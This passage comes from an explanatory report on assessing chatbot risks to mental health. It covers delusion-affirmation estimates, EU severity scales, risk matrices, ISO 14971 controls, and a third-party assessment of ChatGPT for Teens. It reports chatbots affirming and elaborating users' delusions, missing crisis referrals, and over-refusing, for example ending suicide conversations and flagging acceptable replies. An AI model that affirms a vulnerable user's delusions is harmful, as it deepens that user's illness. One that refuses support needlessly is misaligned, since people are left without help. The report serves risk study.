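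The company most needs evidence about the last link. An error of a given size affects the result equally at every step of the multiplication, but the company can reduce the other errors itself by sampling conversations and having clinicians read them. It can't tell from its own records whether someone lost a job or went into hospital. This link is also probably uncertain by more than a factor of three. If the 0.1% could be wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate would still range from 0.7 to 70 cases a week even if the other two inputs were measured perfectly.

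### What is known about each link

For the first link, companies have counts from their own detectors. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody outside OpenAI has validated its figures, and that the figures don't show whether a user has a psychotic illness or a delusion that developed through using a chatbot.

There is more evidence on whether chatbots affirm delusions. Au Yeung and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark in which every model tested reinforced the delusions of simulated users to some degree. On average, the models offered a safety intervention in only about 40% of the turns that called for one, and larger models did no better at avoiding reinforcement. The models were also more likely to reinforce a delusion when the simulated user only hinted at it. The man with the headlights may therefore be at greater risk, because he mostly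 asks for help with tables and number plates. The scores apply to 2025 models, so a company would have to repeat the test on its current product.

Research on the final link, from the chatbot's response to the user's health, is much more limited. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) sorted 119 articles by subject and assessed the kind of evidence in each group.

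| Subject | Articles | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | All conceptual | A list of possible harms, with no rates |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tests with written prompts or cases | Chatbots can respond badly, but the effect on users is unmeasured |
| Over-reliance for thinking and study | 15 | Mostly interviews and correlations, with three experiments | Some causal evidence of worse performance on later tasks |
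| Emotional dependence | 36 | 19 correlational studies at one point in time | A link with depression, anxiety and loneliness, in an uncertain direction |
| "AI psychosis" | 7 | Six conceptual articles and one benchmark | Chatbots can validate delusions in tests, but the effect on patients is unknown |

None of this gives a figure to replace the invented 0.1%. The researchers finished their search in November 2025, included preprints and did not assess the quality of any study. Later work may have produced better evidence, but in August 2026 Au Yeung and colleagues still described the evidence on psychosis as media reports, individual case reports and early observational data.

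### Would the harm have happened anyway?

People with signs of psychosis or mania are at risk of serious harm whether or not they use a chatbot. Suppose 21 of the 7,000 users whose beliefs the assistant affirmed come to serious harm, and 14 of them would have done so without the affirmation. The affirmation then caused the other seven cases. The 0.1% in the worked example has to be the difference between the 0.3% of these users who come to serious harm and the 0.2% who would have anyway.

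By the usual statistical conventions, researchers would have to follow about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference. The groups would also have to be alike in other ways, and they probably wouldn't be, because the people who press their beliefs hardest may hear the most agreement and also be the most ill.

There is good reason to suspect that mental illness sometimes precedes heavy chatbot use. According to Diel and colleagues, people in the early stages of a first psychotic episode often search online for explanations of their experiences, which means that long conversations with a chatbot could be a symptom. They also cite a study that assessed 3,843 adolescents twice and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. The study did not concern psychosis. Still, a company that assumed every troubled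 heavy user had been harmed by its product would overestimate the risk.

Most of the cases that Au Yeung and colleagues reviewed began with ordinary use, and the unusual beliefs grew gradually as the chatbot affirmed and elaborated them. They argue that this differs from older delusions about technology, such as a belief that the television is sending messages, because a chatbot replies and helps develop the delusion. They use the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has established that the chatbot is the cause. One objection to making it a separate diagnosis is that psychiatrists can already record chatbot use as something that triggered or prolonged an illness.

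This more modest role for the chatbot seems the most plausible, and it is enough for a risk assessment. If a chatbot turns a suspicion into a crisis, or makes a bad period last much longer, that is harm even if the person was already unwell. The published cases can't show how often this happens, because journalists and doctors are unlikely to write up a patient whose chatbot use made no difference. The company should therefore use a wide range for the last link, including very low values, but it should not enter zero just because proof is missing. EU law requires companies to take account of the precautionary principle, which the European Commission explains as taking protective measures when there is reason to doubt that a product is safe.

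Chatbots may also prevent harm. In the worked example, there are 133,000 cases a week in which the assistant does not affirm the user's belief. If one in 20,000 of those users got help that averted serious harm, the assistant would prevent about as many cases of serious harm as it caused. Diel and colleagues excluded articles that focused on benefits, and they warn against concluding that the risks outweigh the benefits. They cite reviews in which chatbots showed promise as clinical tools, but the studies behind such reviews typically involved professional oversight or purpose-built products, not unsupervised use of a general assistant.

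Even if the two numbers did cancel out, the company should record them separately, because the injured people are not the ones who benefit, and because the company can try to reduce the seven injuries without giving up the help.

### Heavy users

Measuring risk per person rather than per conversation matters most for people who use a chatbot every day. Suppose an assistant affirms a delusion in 5% of conversations about it, independently each time. Someone who has two such conversations has about a 10% chance of having the delusion affirmed at least once. With one conversation a night for 60 nights, the chance is about 95%. If memory is turned on, the conversations aren't independent, because one affirmation can lead to another.

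Some evidence suggests that heavy users fare worse. Diel and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 981 participants in which the assigned conditions made no significant difference, but voluntary chatbot use predicted worse psychosocial outcomes and more dependence. Because the researchers did not assign this use, loneliness or distress could have caused both the use and the outcomes. The reported cases of psychosis also involve intensive or prolonged use, though those are the cases that reporters and doctors would notice.

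A company can estimate harm separately for its heaviest users, such as the 1% who spend the most hours in conversation, rather than rely on an average across all users. If most of the estimated harm falls in that group, finding out what happens to them in their second month of use would matter more than slightly improving the average response.

### Severity scales

The European Commission's 2024 rules base severity on how fully a person can recover. The right-hand column below is an invented example of how the rules' four levels might apply to the delusion hazard.

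| Level | EU description, shortened | Possible equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | Basic treatment is enough, and recovery is usually complete | A few nights of poor sleep |
| 2, moderate | May need a hospital visit; affects functioning for up to six months | Two months off work and outpatient treatment |
| 3, severe | Normally requires a hospital stay, and affects functioning for more than six months or permanently | A psychotic crisis with a hospital stay and a year of recovery |
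| 4, life-threatening | Could be fatal, or causes more than about 10% disability | A suicide attempt or a serious attack on a neighbour |

Some outcomes fall between levels. Suppose the man is never hospitalised but spends a year convinced that his neighbours are signalling, and loses his job and his marriage. That lasts too long for level 2, but level 3 usually involves a hospital stay. The Commission's separate column for other kinds of harm suits him better, because level 3 there means a significant effect that takes specialist help to reverse. A company should decide in writing how to treat such cases before it rates anything, so that two assessors don't put the same man on different levels.

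The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Attachment A EU Injury Severity Rating Table*, a copy of the older EU scale, advises using severity levels to compare scenarios and set priorities. Whether an injury is acceptable is decided separately, at a later stage.

Clear definitions also don't guarantee consistent ratings. In *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation* (Tamayo, Nishiyama and colleagues, 2026), one nurse rated how badly patients could be hurt if they followed a chatbot's medical answers. The scale ran from 1, for discomfort or inconvenience, to 5, for life-threatening or irreversible harm. The nurse gave five question-and-answer pairs scores between 1 and 3.

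The nurse gave the highest score to an answer that made rheumatism sound easy to cure, but the experts who had labelled the data found no medical risk in it. They did find a risk in two other answers, on care for an elderly person and on a blister, which the nurse scored at only 1 and 2. Perhaps the nurse and the experts were judging different things, since an answer can be inaccurate without being dangerous. Because only one nurse rated the answers, the researchers could not measure agreement, and they acknowledge that personal bias may have affected the scores. They also did not assess how likely the harm was, so the scores measure severity rather than risk. A company would do better to have several clinicians rate each scenario independently and to publish how often they agreed.

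### Risk matrices

The grid in the 2024 rules is a risk matrix, a table that gives a single rating for each combination of probability and severity. The probability is the chance that the scenario happens during the product's foreseeable lifetime.

| Probability | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | High | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 10 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
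| Over 1 in 100 | Medium | Serious | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 1,000 | Low | High | Serious | Serious |
| Over 1 in 10,000 | Low | Medium | High | Serious |
| Over 1 in 100,000 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Over 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Under 1 in 1,000,000 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, is the best-known criticism of such tables. Cox showed that a matrix can give very different risks the same rating and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. When frequent harms are mild and severe harms are rare, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Chatbot harms probably follow this pattern, since mild distress is far more common than death.

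The EU grid's ratings reflect differences in probability poorly. A 60% chance of death and a 1 in 9,000 chance are both rated "serious", though the first is 5,400 times as high. A 1 in 11,000 chance is slightly smaller than 1 in 9,000 but is rated only "high". When an estimate is near a cutoff, an assessor who wants a lower rating has to change it only slightly.

A bigger problem for chatbots is that the grid leaves out the number of users. It rates a 1 in 2 million chance of death as "low". That seems reasonable for a power tool with 10,000 owners, but for an assistant with one billion users it means 500 deaths.

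The final rating also reflects only the worst scenario. The European Commission defends this rule in its 2019 guidelines by arguing that an assessor can invent hundreds of scenarios, so a total would rise with the number the assessor thought of. That is a fair reason not to add up rough guesses. But the rule gives the same rating to a product with one serious risk and a product with ten, although the guidelines allow faster or stronger action when there are several.

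A matrix is still useful for sorting a long hazard log in an afternoon, and to use one the team has to write down a probability and a severity that others can dispute. For the hazards near the top, the log should also give numbers next to the rating, including the range and the expected number of people harmed.

### The average user and the most vulnerable

The grid's rating of the worked example depends on whose risk the company enters. The table below is based on an assumed constant weekly risk and a product lifetime of one year, since a chatbot changes too often for a longer period to mean much.

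| Person | Chance of serious harm in a year | Rating at level 3 | Rating at level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of all one billion users | 1 in 2.7 million | Low | Low |
| A user who shows possible signs for four weeks | 1 in 25,000 | Medium | High |
| A user who shows possible signs all year | 1 in 1,900 | High | Serious |

Every row totals 364 injured people a year. The average is correct but describes almost nobody, because in any week 99.93% of users face none of this risk and the rest face about 1,400 times the average.

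The rating for the third person is also fairly stable. At level 4, it ranges from high to serious across the lowest and highest estimates from the sensitivity analysis, so the company doesn't need a precise figure to know that this hazard deserves attention.

The EU method starts with an intended user and foreseeable use. *Safety Gate*, from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA), notes that finding a product's highest risk may also require scenarios for different consumers, including "very vulnerable consumers". The highest rating counts, so if the harm could be fatal, the rating for the worked example is the one in the third row.

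An authority might not have to do the calculation. Under the 2024 rules, it may presume a serious risk if a product is linked to probable harm at level 3 or 4 and consumers can't reasonably be expected to protect themselves. The second condition could cover someone who is losing touch with reality, who would struggle to notice that the assistant is making things worse. A company could reply that the link between its product and such harm is unproven, and the dispute would again be about causation.

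A team can also go too far in looking for the most vulnerable user, because it can always define a smaller group at greater risk, down to one man who lives alone and hasn't slept for four days. It makes sense to stop at groups that the product could detect and treat differently, such as teenagers or people who bring up the same suspicion night after night.

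## Risk controls and how to check that they work

A risk control removes a hazard or lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. To protect the man with the headlights, Wren's maker could remove the memory feature, add a classifier to detect repeated suspicions, or print "Wren can make mistakes" under every reply. A hazard log could list all three as controls for the delusion hazard, but the printed warning would probably protect him very little.

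### Design, safeguards and warnings

Under ISO 14971, manufacturers must give first preference to safe design, then to protective measures such as barriers and alarms, and last to warnings, instructions and training. *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, includes examples for electrical equipment. The best solution is a device whose live parts nobody can touch, followed by a protective cover and then a high-voltage warning.

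ISO bases this order on experience. A safe design is likely to stay effective, but even good guards can fail, and people sometimes bypass them or don't follow warnings. Risk controls for chatbots fall into the same three groups.

| Kind | Measure | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Remove a persona that acts as a friend or lover | The default assistant doesn't behave the same way |
| Design | Remove memory | The user doesn't retell the whole story each night |
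| Design | Keep minors off the product | The company can tell who is a minor |
| Safeguard | Classifiers that flag or block messages | They recognise the danger in time |
| Safeguard | Routing to another model | The router picks the right conversations, and the other model handles them better |
| Safeguard | Crisis referral | The chatbot notices the crisis, and the user contacts the service |
| Warning | Parental alerts | A parent has linked the accounts, reads the alert and responds well |
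| Warning | Break reminders | The user stops |
| Warning | Disclaimers | The user reads them and acts on them |

Some measures are hard to classify. BSI counts alarms as safeguards, so a parental alert could belong in the middle group, but it protects nobody until a parent acts on it. Training a model not to affirm delusions changes the design, but it makes the hazard less likely without eliminating it. The effectiveness of a ban on minors depends on how reliably the age check identifies them.

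OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) lists several of the company's risk controls. OpenAI filters child sexual abuse material out of its training data. Classifiers check text, images and audio in real time, and a router moves conversations that show acute distress to a different model. Parents can turn off the chatbot's memory feature for a teenager and receive alerts about possible self-harm.

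### Why companies rely on safeguards and warnings

A chatbot company has some good reasons to prefer safeguards to removing the hazard itself. The delusion hazard comes from the ability to discuss anything at length, which also makes a general-purpose assistant useful. Removing that ability would make it a different product.

Removing a feature also affects everyone who uses it. At the rate in Wren's usage sample, only about 1,800 of its four million users return to the same suspicion on ten or more days. A classifier could turn off memory for those people and leave it on for the rest. Safeguards are also quicker to add because a company can often put a filter around a model without retraining it.

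But companies also have a financial reason to prefer disclaimers to design changes. A disclaimer costs almost nothing, while removing memory and a warm persona could reduce revenue because these features bring people back.

Warnings also rely largely on the people the company is trying to protect, or their families, to act. Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues that parental controls fail to help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families. A small-print warning that the chatbot can make mistakes is also unlikely to help someone who is losing touch with reality.

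A company that makes a general-purpose assistant will probably have to rely heavily on safeguards to reduce risk, but it should still record which design changes it considered and why it rejected them. Many design changes are smaller than removing a whole feature. For example, Wren's maker could keep the memory feature but prevent it from storing accusations against other people.

### Checking that a control is in place and works

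ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to verify first that every control is in the finished product, and then that it reduces the risk.

The first check matters because chatbot companies release features gradually, and the app and the website may differ. OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was adding parental alerts about eating disorders, but they went live on 10 September, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). A parent who relied on the announcement would have been without the alerts for more than three weeks.

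A control can also be running but have no effect. Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, tested SHIELD, a second AI model that reads each exchange and adds a warning if the chatbot encourages problems such as over-attachment or isolation. When they used Llama Guard 4, an existing safety model, in the same role, it detected none of the inappropriate replies. A company that checked only whether the filter was on would have missed this failure.

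In the main test, the researchers put 100 invented prompts to five chatbot models. A clinician with experience as a psychotherapist judged 64 of the 498 replies inappropriate. SHIELD detected 38 of these and missed 26, which is 5.2% of all replies. The researchers describe this as a fall in concerning content from 12.9% to 5.2%, but that is true only if a warning solves the problem every time. They did not test how real users react to the warnings, and each conversation was a single exchange.

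The table below applies both checks to an invented update, Wren 3.4. The last column shows whether each control creates a new risk or increases an existing one, which ISO 14971 also requires manufacturers to consider.

| Control | Is it in place? | Does it work? | New or increased risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory no longer stores accusations against other people | For new notes, but 140 old ones remain | Wren affirms the delusion in 7 of 20 two-month scripts, down from 13 | A stalking victim has to explain her situation again every night |
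| The classifier tracks the people under suspicion | Yes | It flags 17 of 20 scripts by the third day, up from 6 | Reviewers read more private conversations, including ordinary rows about parking |
| The router sends flagged conversations to a more careful model | On the website, but not in the Android app | Wren gives way in 3 of 50 conversations, down from 9 | Wren doubts a real danger in 12 of 50 conversations with stalking victims, up from 5 |
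| A message suggests a break after an hour | Yes | 11% of users stop within ten minutes, compared with 10% without it | The team may count it as protection |

The classifier's result is good, but a flag helps the man only if it changes what happens next, so the team also has to test the classifier together with the router and the reviewers. The router's result is more troubling because the new model makes Wren less likely to give in to a deluded user but more likely to dismiss a woman in danger. Under ISO 14971, the team has to assess that increased risk before it can consider the control complete.

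### Risks that controls create

False alarms are the easiest of these risks to measure. SHIELD flagged 22 acceptable replies as well as the 38 inappropriate ones, so more than a third of its interventions were wrong. That proportion would be higher if inappropriate replies were rarer in real use than in the test, as with the detector for suicidal planning.

A company can adjust the balance between unnecessary interventions and missed inappropriate replies, but it can't avoid the trade-off. With its shortest instructions, SHIELD intervened wrongly in 2.4% of conversations instead of 4.6%, but the inappropriate replies it missed rose from 5.2% to 9.0% of all replies. The better setting depends on what the intervention does, since an unnecessary line of text is a minor nuisance but an unnecessary alert to a parent could do real harm.

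Losing privacy can itself lead to harm. According to *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI*, parents cannot read a teenager's conversations by default, and OpenAI shares only what they or emergency responders need to protect the teenager. But some parents are the source of the danger. One of the Youth AI Safety Institute's test characters, a suicidal 14-year-old, lives with an abusive father and fears what he would do if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counted the lack of an alert as a failure, though alerting her father might have put her in more danger.

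Controls can also turn away people who need help. A chatbot that ends every conversation about suicide avoids giving a harmful response, but it leaves the user without support. OpenAI's stated policy is to use the under-18 version when it is unsure of someone's age, so an adult may have to give identity documents to another company to regain full service.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI announced safety summaries, a control for dangers that develop over several conversations. For example, a user might hint at violence on Monday and ask a question on Thursday that looks harmless on its own.

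A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short factual note about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern in a later conversation. With that context, ChatGPT can calm the situation, refuse to give dangerous details or suggest a safer alternative. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much earlier context to include and how long to take it into account. The notes are separate from the memory that ChatGPT uses to personalise its replies.

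OpenAI tested the May updates, which also included new training, on difficult conversations.

| Test | Improvement for suicide and self-harm | Improvement for harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

These figures show improvements in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response. OpenAI didn't publish starting rates for them or for the October 2025 figures on real conversations, so readers can't tell how often ChatGPT still fails.

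In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Factual errors in a note matter because they can affect later conversations, as when Wren saved the man's suspicion as a fact. Similarly, a novelist's question about poisons could lead to a note that makes ChatGPT more cautious in answering her next question.

OpenAI checked for side effects and found that users in everyday chats showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. This is good evidence that the control doesn't spoil ordinary use, but not evidence of how a mistaken summary affects the few people who get one.

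The summaries cover only self-harm, suicide and harm to others, so the man with the headlights might not get a summary until he talks about hurting a neighbour, which could be two months too late. A version for delusions would need to describe his belief without endorsing it.

### The ChatGPT for Teens assessment

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It uses the same app and model as ordinary ChatGPT, with extra settings, classifiers and interface features for accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Child safety experts interviewed for Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* agreed that it needed extensive independent testing before anyone could recommend it.

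The Youth AI Safety Institute had tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August. It repeated the tests between 25 August and 28 September. In total it used more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch. In October it rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it was safe.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the institute's funders include philanthropies and makers of technologies it evaluates, and that it alone controls its findings. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that OpenAI helps fund Common Sense Media. That funding would be more a reason to suspect leniency, but the institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating. Common Sense Media also campaigns for stronger protection of children, which could bias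 the assessment toward harshness.

#### Parental alerts

The institute's testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as teenagers in crisis and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert, either within OpenAI's one-hour target or later.

The institute received four alerts during its longer tests. Two came before the launch, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and two came after the launch, within an hour. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on weeks of worrying conversations than on how serious a message is.

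OpenAI objected that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking. It told the institute that linking takes about three hours, and later added this to a help page. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, and it stood by its interpretation.

OpenAI's objection weakens the institute's explanation, though it can't explain why some accounts linked for longer also produced no alerts. The accounts that did produce alerts had weeks of history, but they had also been linked for weeks, and at least some were on paid plans, while all the new accounts were free. A better test would run the same script on accounts of the same type, all linked for several days, and vary only their history. For a parent, a three-hour gap in protection is a weakness whatever causes it.

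#### Crisis referrals

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT's responses to those 201 prompts included each kind of help.

| Help offered | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
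| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

ChatGPT therefore missed more than one in four of the referrals. The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop in hotline referrals, which fell from 63% to 3% for depression. The institute can't tell whether the teen settings caused these changes, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The institute also didn't measure how often its raters agreed.

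The institute treats five severe harms as "red lines" and expects a referral in at least 95% of the cases that need one. ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm (88%), eating disorders (83%), and psychosis and mania.

In one of the psychosis conversations, which resembled the delusion hazard, a tester described more and more coincidences that felt personally significant, and ChatGPT replied, "You can keep talking with me about what you're noticing." In another, a tester reported hearing voices and not sleeping for three days, then claimed to be joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from memory, but also suggested talking to an adult. Letting users delete memories protects their privacy, but here it could also have erased the warning signs.

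According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI replied that its own, larger data showed more hotline information appearing for users under 18 during the period. Both findings could be right if more teenagers were using ChatGPT, or if hotlines were appearing for people who didn't need them. The institute itself found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which called for one.

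#### Age prediction

Teenagers can avoid the protections by registering as adults, so OpenAI also tries to predict users' ages from their behaviour. The institute tested this with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts about topics such as middle-school homework and locker combinations, and also stated that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged this age, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version.

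OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to predict a user's age, and that it applies some extra protections in the meantime, though weaker ones than teen accounts get. The test was therefore too short to show that the accounts would never have switched, but it did show that a 13-year-old can spend a week on an adult account without the full teen protections.

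#### What held, and what parents may expect

ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual role-play request in the tests. It generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. For example, it refused to give a 13-year-old a minimum calorie target or help her hide her behaviour from her mother. The clinical reviewers judged much of its mental health advice sound. These protections control what ChatGPT writes, while the alerts and age prediction also depend on detecting something about the user.

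Other features worked only partly. In nearly 2,000 prompts, testers saw two break reminders, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions split across several chats, so a teenager who keeps opening new chats might never get one. When testers asked ChatGPT to do their homework, it suggested its tutoring mode, Study mode, in 91% of runs. But it still completed all 80 assignments, whereas before the launch it completed about 80% of them.

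Parents can also set Study Hours, during which new chats start in Study mode, but teenagers can leave that mode by deleting a short prefix from a message. OpenAI told Fried that it made the feature flexible on purpose, on the advice of teenagers and education experts. The two sides are judging the control against different aims. A company should therefore write down what each control is meant to achieve before testing it, and describe the control to parents in the same terms.

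In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that parents would take the launch to mean "this chatbot will tell you if your kid is in trouble". Parents who believe that may watch less closely. Suppose a parent would notice 40% of crises without alerts, but only 10% when relying on them. If the alerts detect crises independently of the parent, they have to catch at least a third of crises to make up for the lost attention. OpenAI could reduce this risk by telling parents, on the screen where they link the accounts, when alerts will start working and what share of crises they miss.

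## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

Suppose the maker of the assistant with one billion weekly users retrains it, and it then affirms delusions 65% less often. If nothing else changes, the estimate falls from seven cases of serious harm a week to about 2.5, and the range falls from 0.3–189 to about 0.1–66. The company then has to decide whether to accept a residual risk of serious harm to somewhere between 5 and more than 3,400 people a year. It can't decide from the percentage reduction alone, because that is the same at both ends of the range.

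Even a perfect count of injuries wouldn't show how many are too many. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". Those values are hard to infer from what people do. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes social acceptance of a risk from its ethical acceptability, and the two can easily differ here. A billion people use this assistant, but most have probably never heard that it could worsen a delusion.

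Someone therefore has to choose a criterion before the results arrive. It has to specify whose risk counts and which part of the range has to pass, because 0.1 and 66 cases a week would lead to different decisions. The criterion should also concern harm. The Youth AI Safety Institute's 95% threshold for crisis referrals is easy to check, but it limits poor responses rather than injuries.

### A fixed limit

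A company could set a maximum risk that it will not exceed, whatever the benefits. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). The developers of the most advanced AI models mostly set thresholds for a model's capabilities instead. Ziosi and colleagues consider these thresholds poorly suited to risks that a model's performance alone doesn't reveal.

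Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has guidelines for the annual risk of death. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the upper limit at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk between these levels is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable.

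The table applies the limits for the public to the assistant's remaining risk after the 65% cut. It uses another invented figure, that one in ten cases of serious harm is a death.

| Person | Estimated chance of death in a year | Range | HSE's region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of all one billion users | 1 in 78 million | 1 in 2.1 billion to 1 in 2.9 million | Broadly acceptable |
| A user who shows possible signs for four weeks | 1 in 710,000 | 1 in 19 million to 1 in 26,000 | Tolerable or broadly acceptable |
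| A user who shows possible signs all year | 1 in 55,000 | 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 2,000 | Any of the three |

If the company used the average user's risk, it could accept the risk at once, even though about 13 people a year would die. But HSE tells its inspectors to assess a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard, so the last row is the relevant one. That user's risk was already in the tolerable region before the cut, at 1 in 19,000, and on the central estimate it stays there afterwards. The range around that estimate is so wide that the true risk could be in any region.

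If the company requires the top of the range to pass, it may have to restrict a product that helps millions of people, simply because nobody has measured the last link in the chain. HSE acknowledges this objection, noting that in practice fixed limits may rest on unrealistic worst cases and lead to disproportionate costs. But if the company uses the middle of the range, its users bear the risk that the true figure is higher, and they can't do the research that would narrow the range. A reasonable compromise is to require the top of the range to pass, and to restrict features for the most exposed users until it does.

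### As low as reasonably practicable

The test for the tolerable region comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner could leave out a safety measure only if the money, time and trouble it required were in "gross disproportion" to the risk it would prevent.

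Suppose a further control for the delusion hazard would cost £20 million a year and prevent half of the remaining cases. On the central estimate, it would prevent 64 cases a year at about £310,000 each. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so this cost is unlikely to be grossly disproportionate, and the company should add the control. But across the full range of estimates, the cost per case could be between £12,000 and £8.5 million. HSE has no formula for deciding when a cost is grossly disproportionate, although it expects companies to spend proportionately more as the risk increases.

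Under HSE's guidance, a company can't justify omitting a measure by arguing that it is unable to afford it, and it has to subtract any benefit to itself from the measure's cost. A practice that is universal in an industry isn't necessarily good practice, so a chatbot company can't defend a printed disclaimer by pointing out that its competitors have one too. If a measure creates a different hazard, the company has to reduce that risk as well, and should drop the measure if the new risk would still be greater than the one the measure prevents.

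On its own, this criterion sets no upper limit on harm, so a chatbot that did terrible harm would pass if every remedy were expensive enough. Many industries therefore add a fixed limit on risk, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes. The company also does the calculation itself, and it has an incentive to overestimate the cost and underestimate the harm.

Stricter wording doesn't necessarily help. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticises the European Commission's original demand that companies reduce risks "as far as possible", arguing that in practice a vaguely defined "state of the art" would determine how much risk society has to bear. It suggests "as low as reasonably practicable" as a compromise, with the public and a politically legitimate regulator helping to decide what is reasonable.

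### No worse than the alternative

A principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to add no more risk than the existing state of the art. For the man with the headlights, that would mean comparing the assistant's risk with that of using a search engine, asking a forum, or getting no help at all.

A search engine might lead him to pages that support his suspicion, but it wouldn't agree with him for two months. People on a forum might encourage him more than any chatbot, or one of them might tell him to see a doctor. With nobody to talk to at three in the morning, he might go to bed or confront a neighbour. The company doesn't know which of these he would have done, and another user's alternatives would be different. The comparison is still worth making because withdrawing an assistant could drive some people to something worse.

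However, a company can choose a comparison it will pass. Ziosi and colleagues list AI developers' baselines, which include human performance, competitors' models and a company's own previous model. They warn that shifting baselines could let the total risk grow without anyone noticing. Suppose a company compares each version with the last, using tests that can't detect a 5% increase in risk. If each release raised the risk by 5%, ten in a row could pass and leave it 63% higher. Keeping the same baseline from year to year would prevent this drift. The 65% fall is also a comparison with the company's own previous model, and a large fall is easier to achieve if that model was bad.

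### Benefits against risks

Suppose the assistant saves each of its billion users one minute a week, or about 1,900 years of human time in total. If each of the 2.5 people who come to serious harm loses the equivalent of 40 healthy years, the loss is about 100 years a week. The time saved is far greater than this loss, but it was also far greater than the loss of 280 years a week before the cut, so by this reasoning the company never had to fix anything.

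Many people would reject that conclusion because it lets tiny gains for many people outweigh severe harm to a few. Saving a billion people a minute each doesn't help the man who has lost his job and his marriage. The people harmed also didn't agree to the exchange. A man who is losing touch with reality can't weigh the risk that a chatbot will make his condition worse, and the neighbour he attacks may never have used one. HSE's stricter limit for the public than for workers is one way to protect people who haven't chosen a risk.

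Ignoring benefits would also be a mistake, since the same assistant may keep other troubled users out of hospital. ISO 14971 counts only benefits to health, so the time users save would not count. A company could go further and ask whether the assistant does more good than harm among people who show signs of psychosis. The people at risk would then largely be the ones who benefit, although the neighbour would bear the risk without benefiting. The company would currently have little evidence of either the good or the harm. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify.

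Combining the criteria, as the UK's Health and Safety Executive does, makes the most sense. A fixed limit protects the people most at risk. Below that limit, the company keeps reducing the risk until further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Health benefits can then help to justify the remaining risk. Comparing the chatbot with the alternatives is a useful check, but by itself it is a weak reason to accept a risk.

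### Criteria for Wren

Wren's maker might have set these criteria before it tested Wren 3.4:

| Criterion | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
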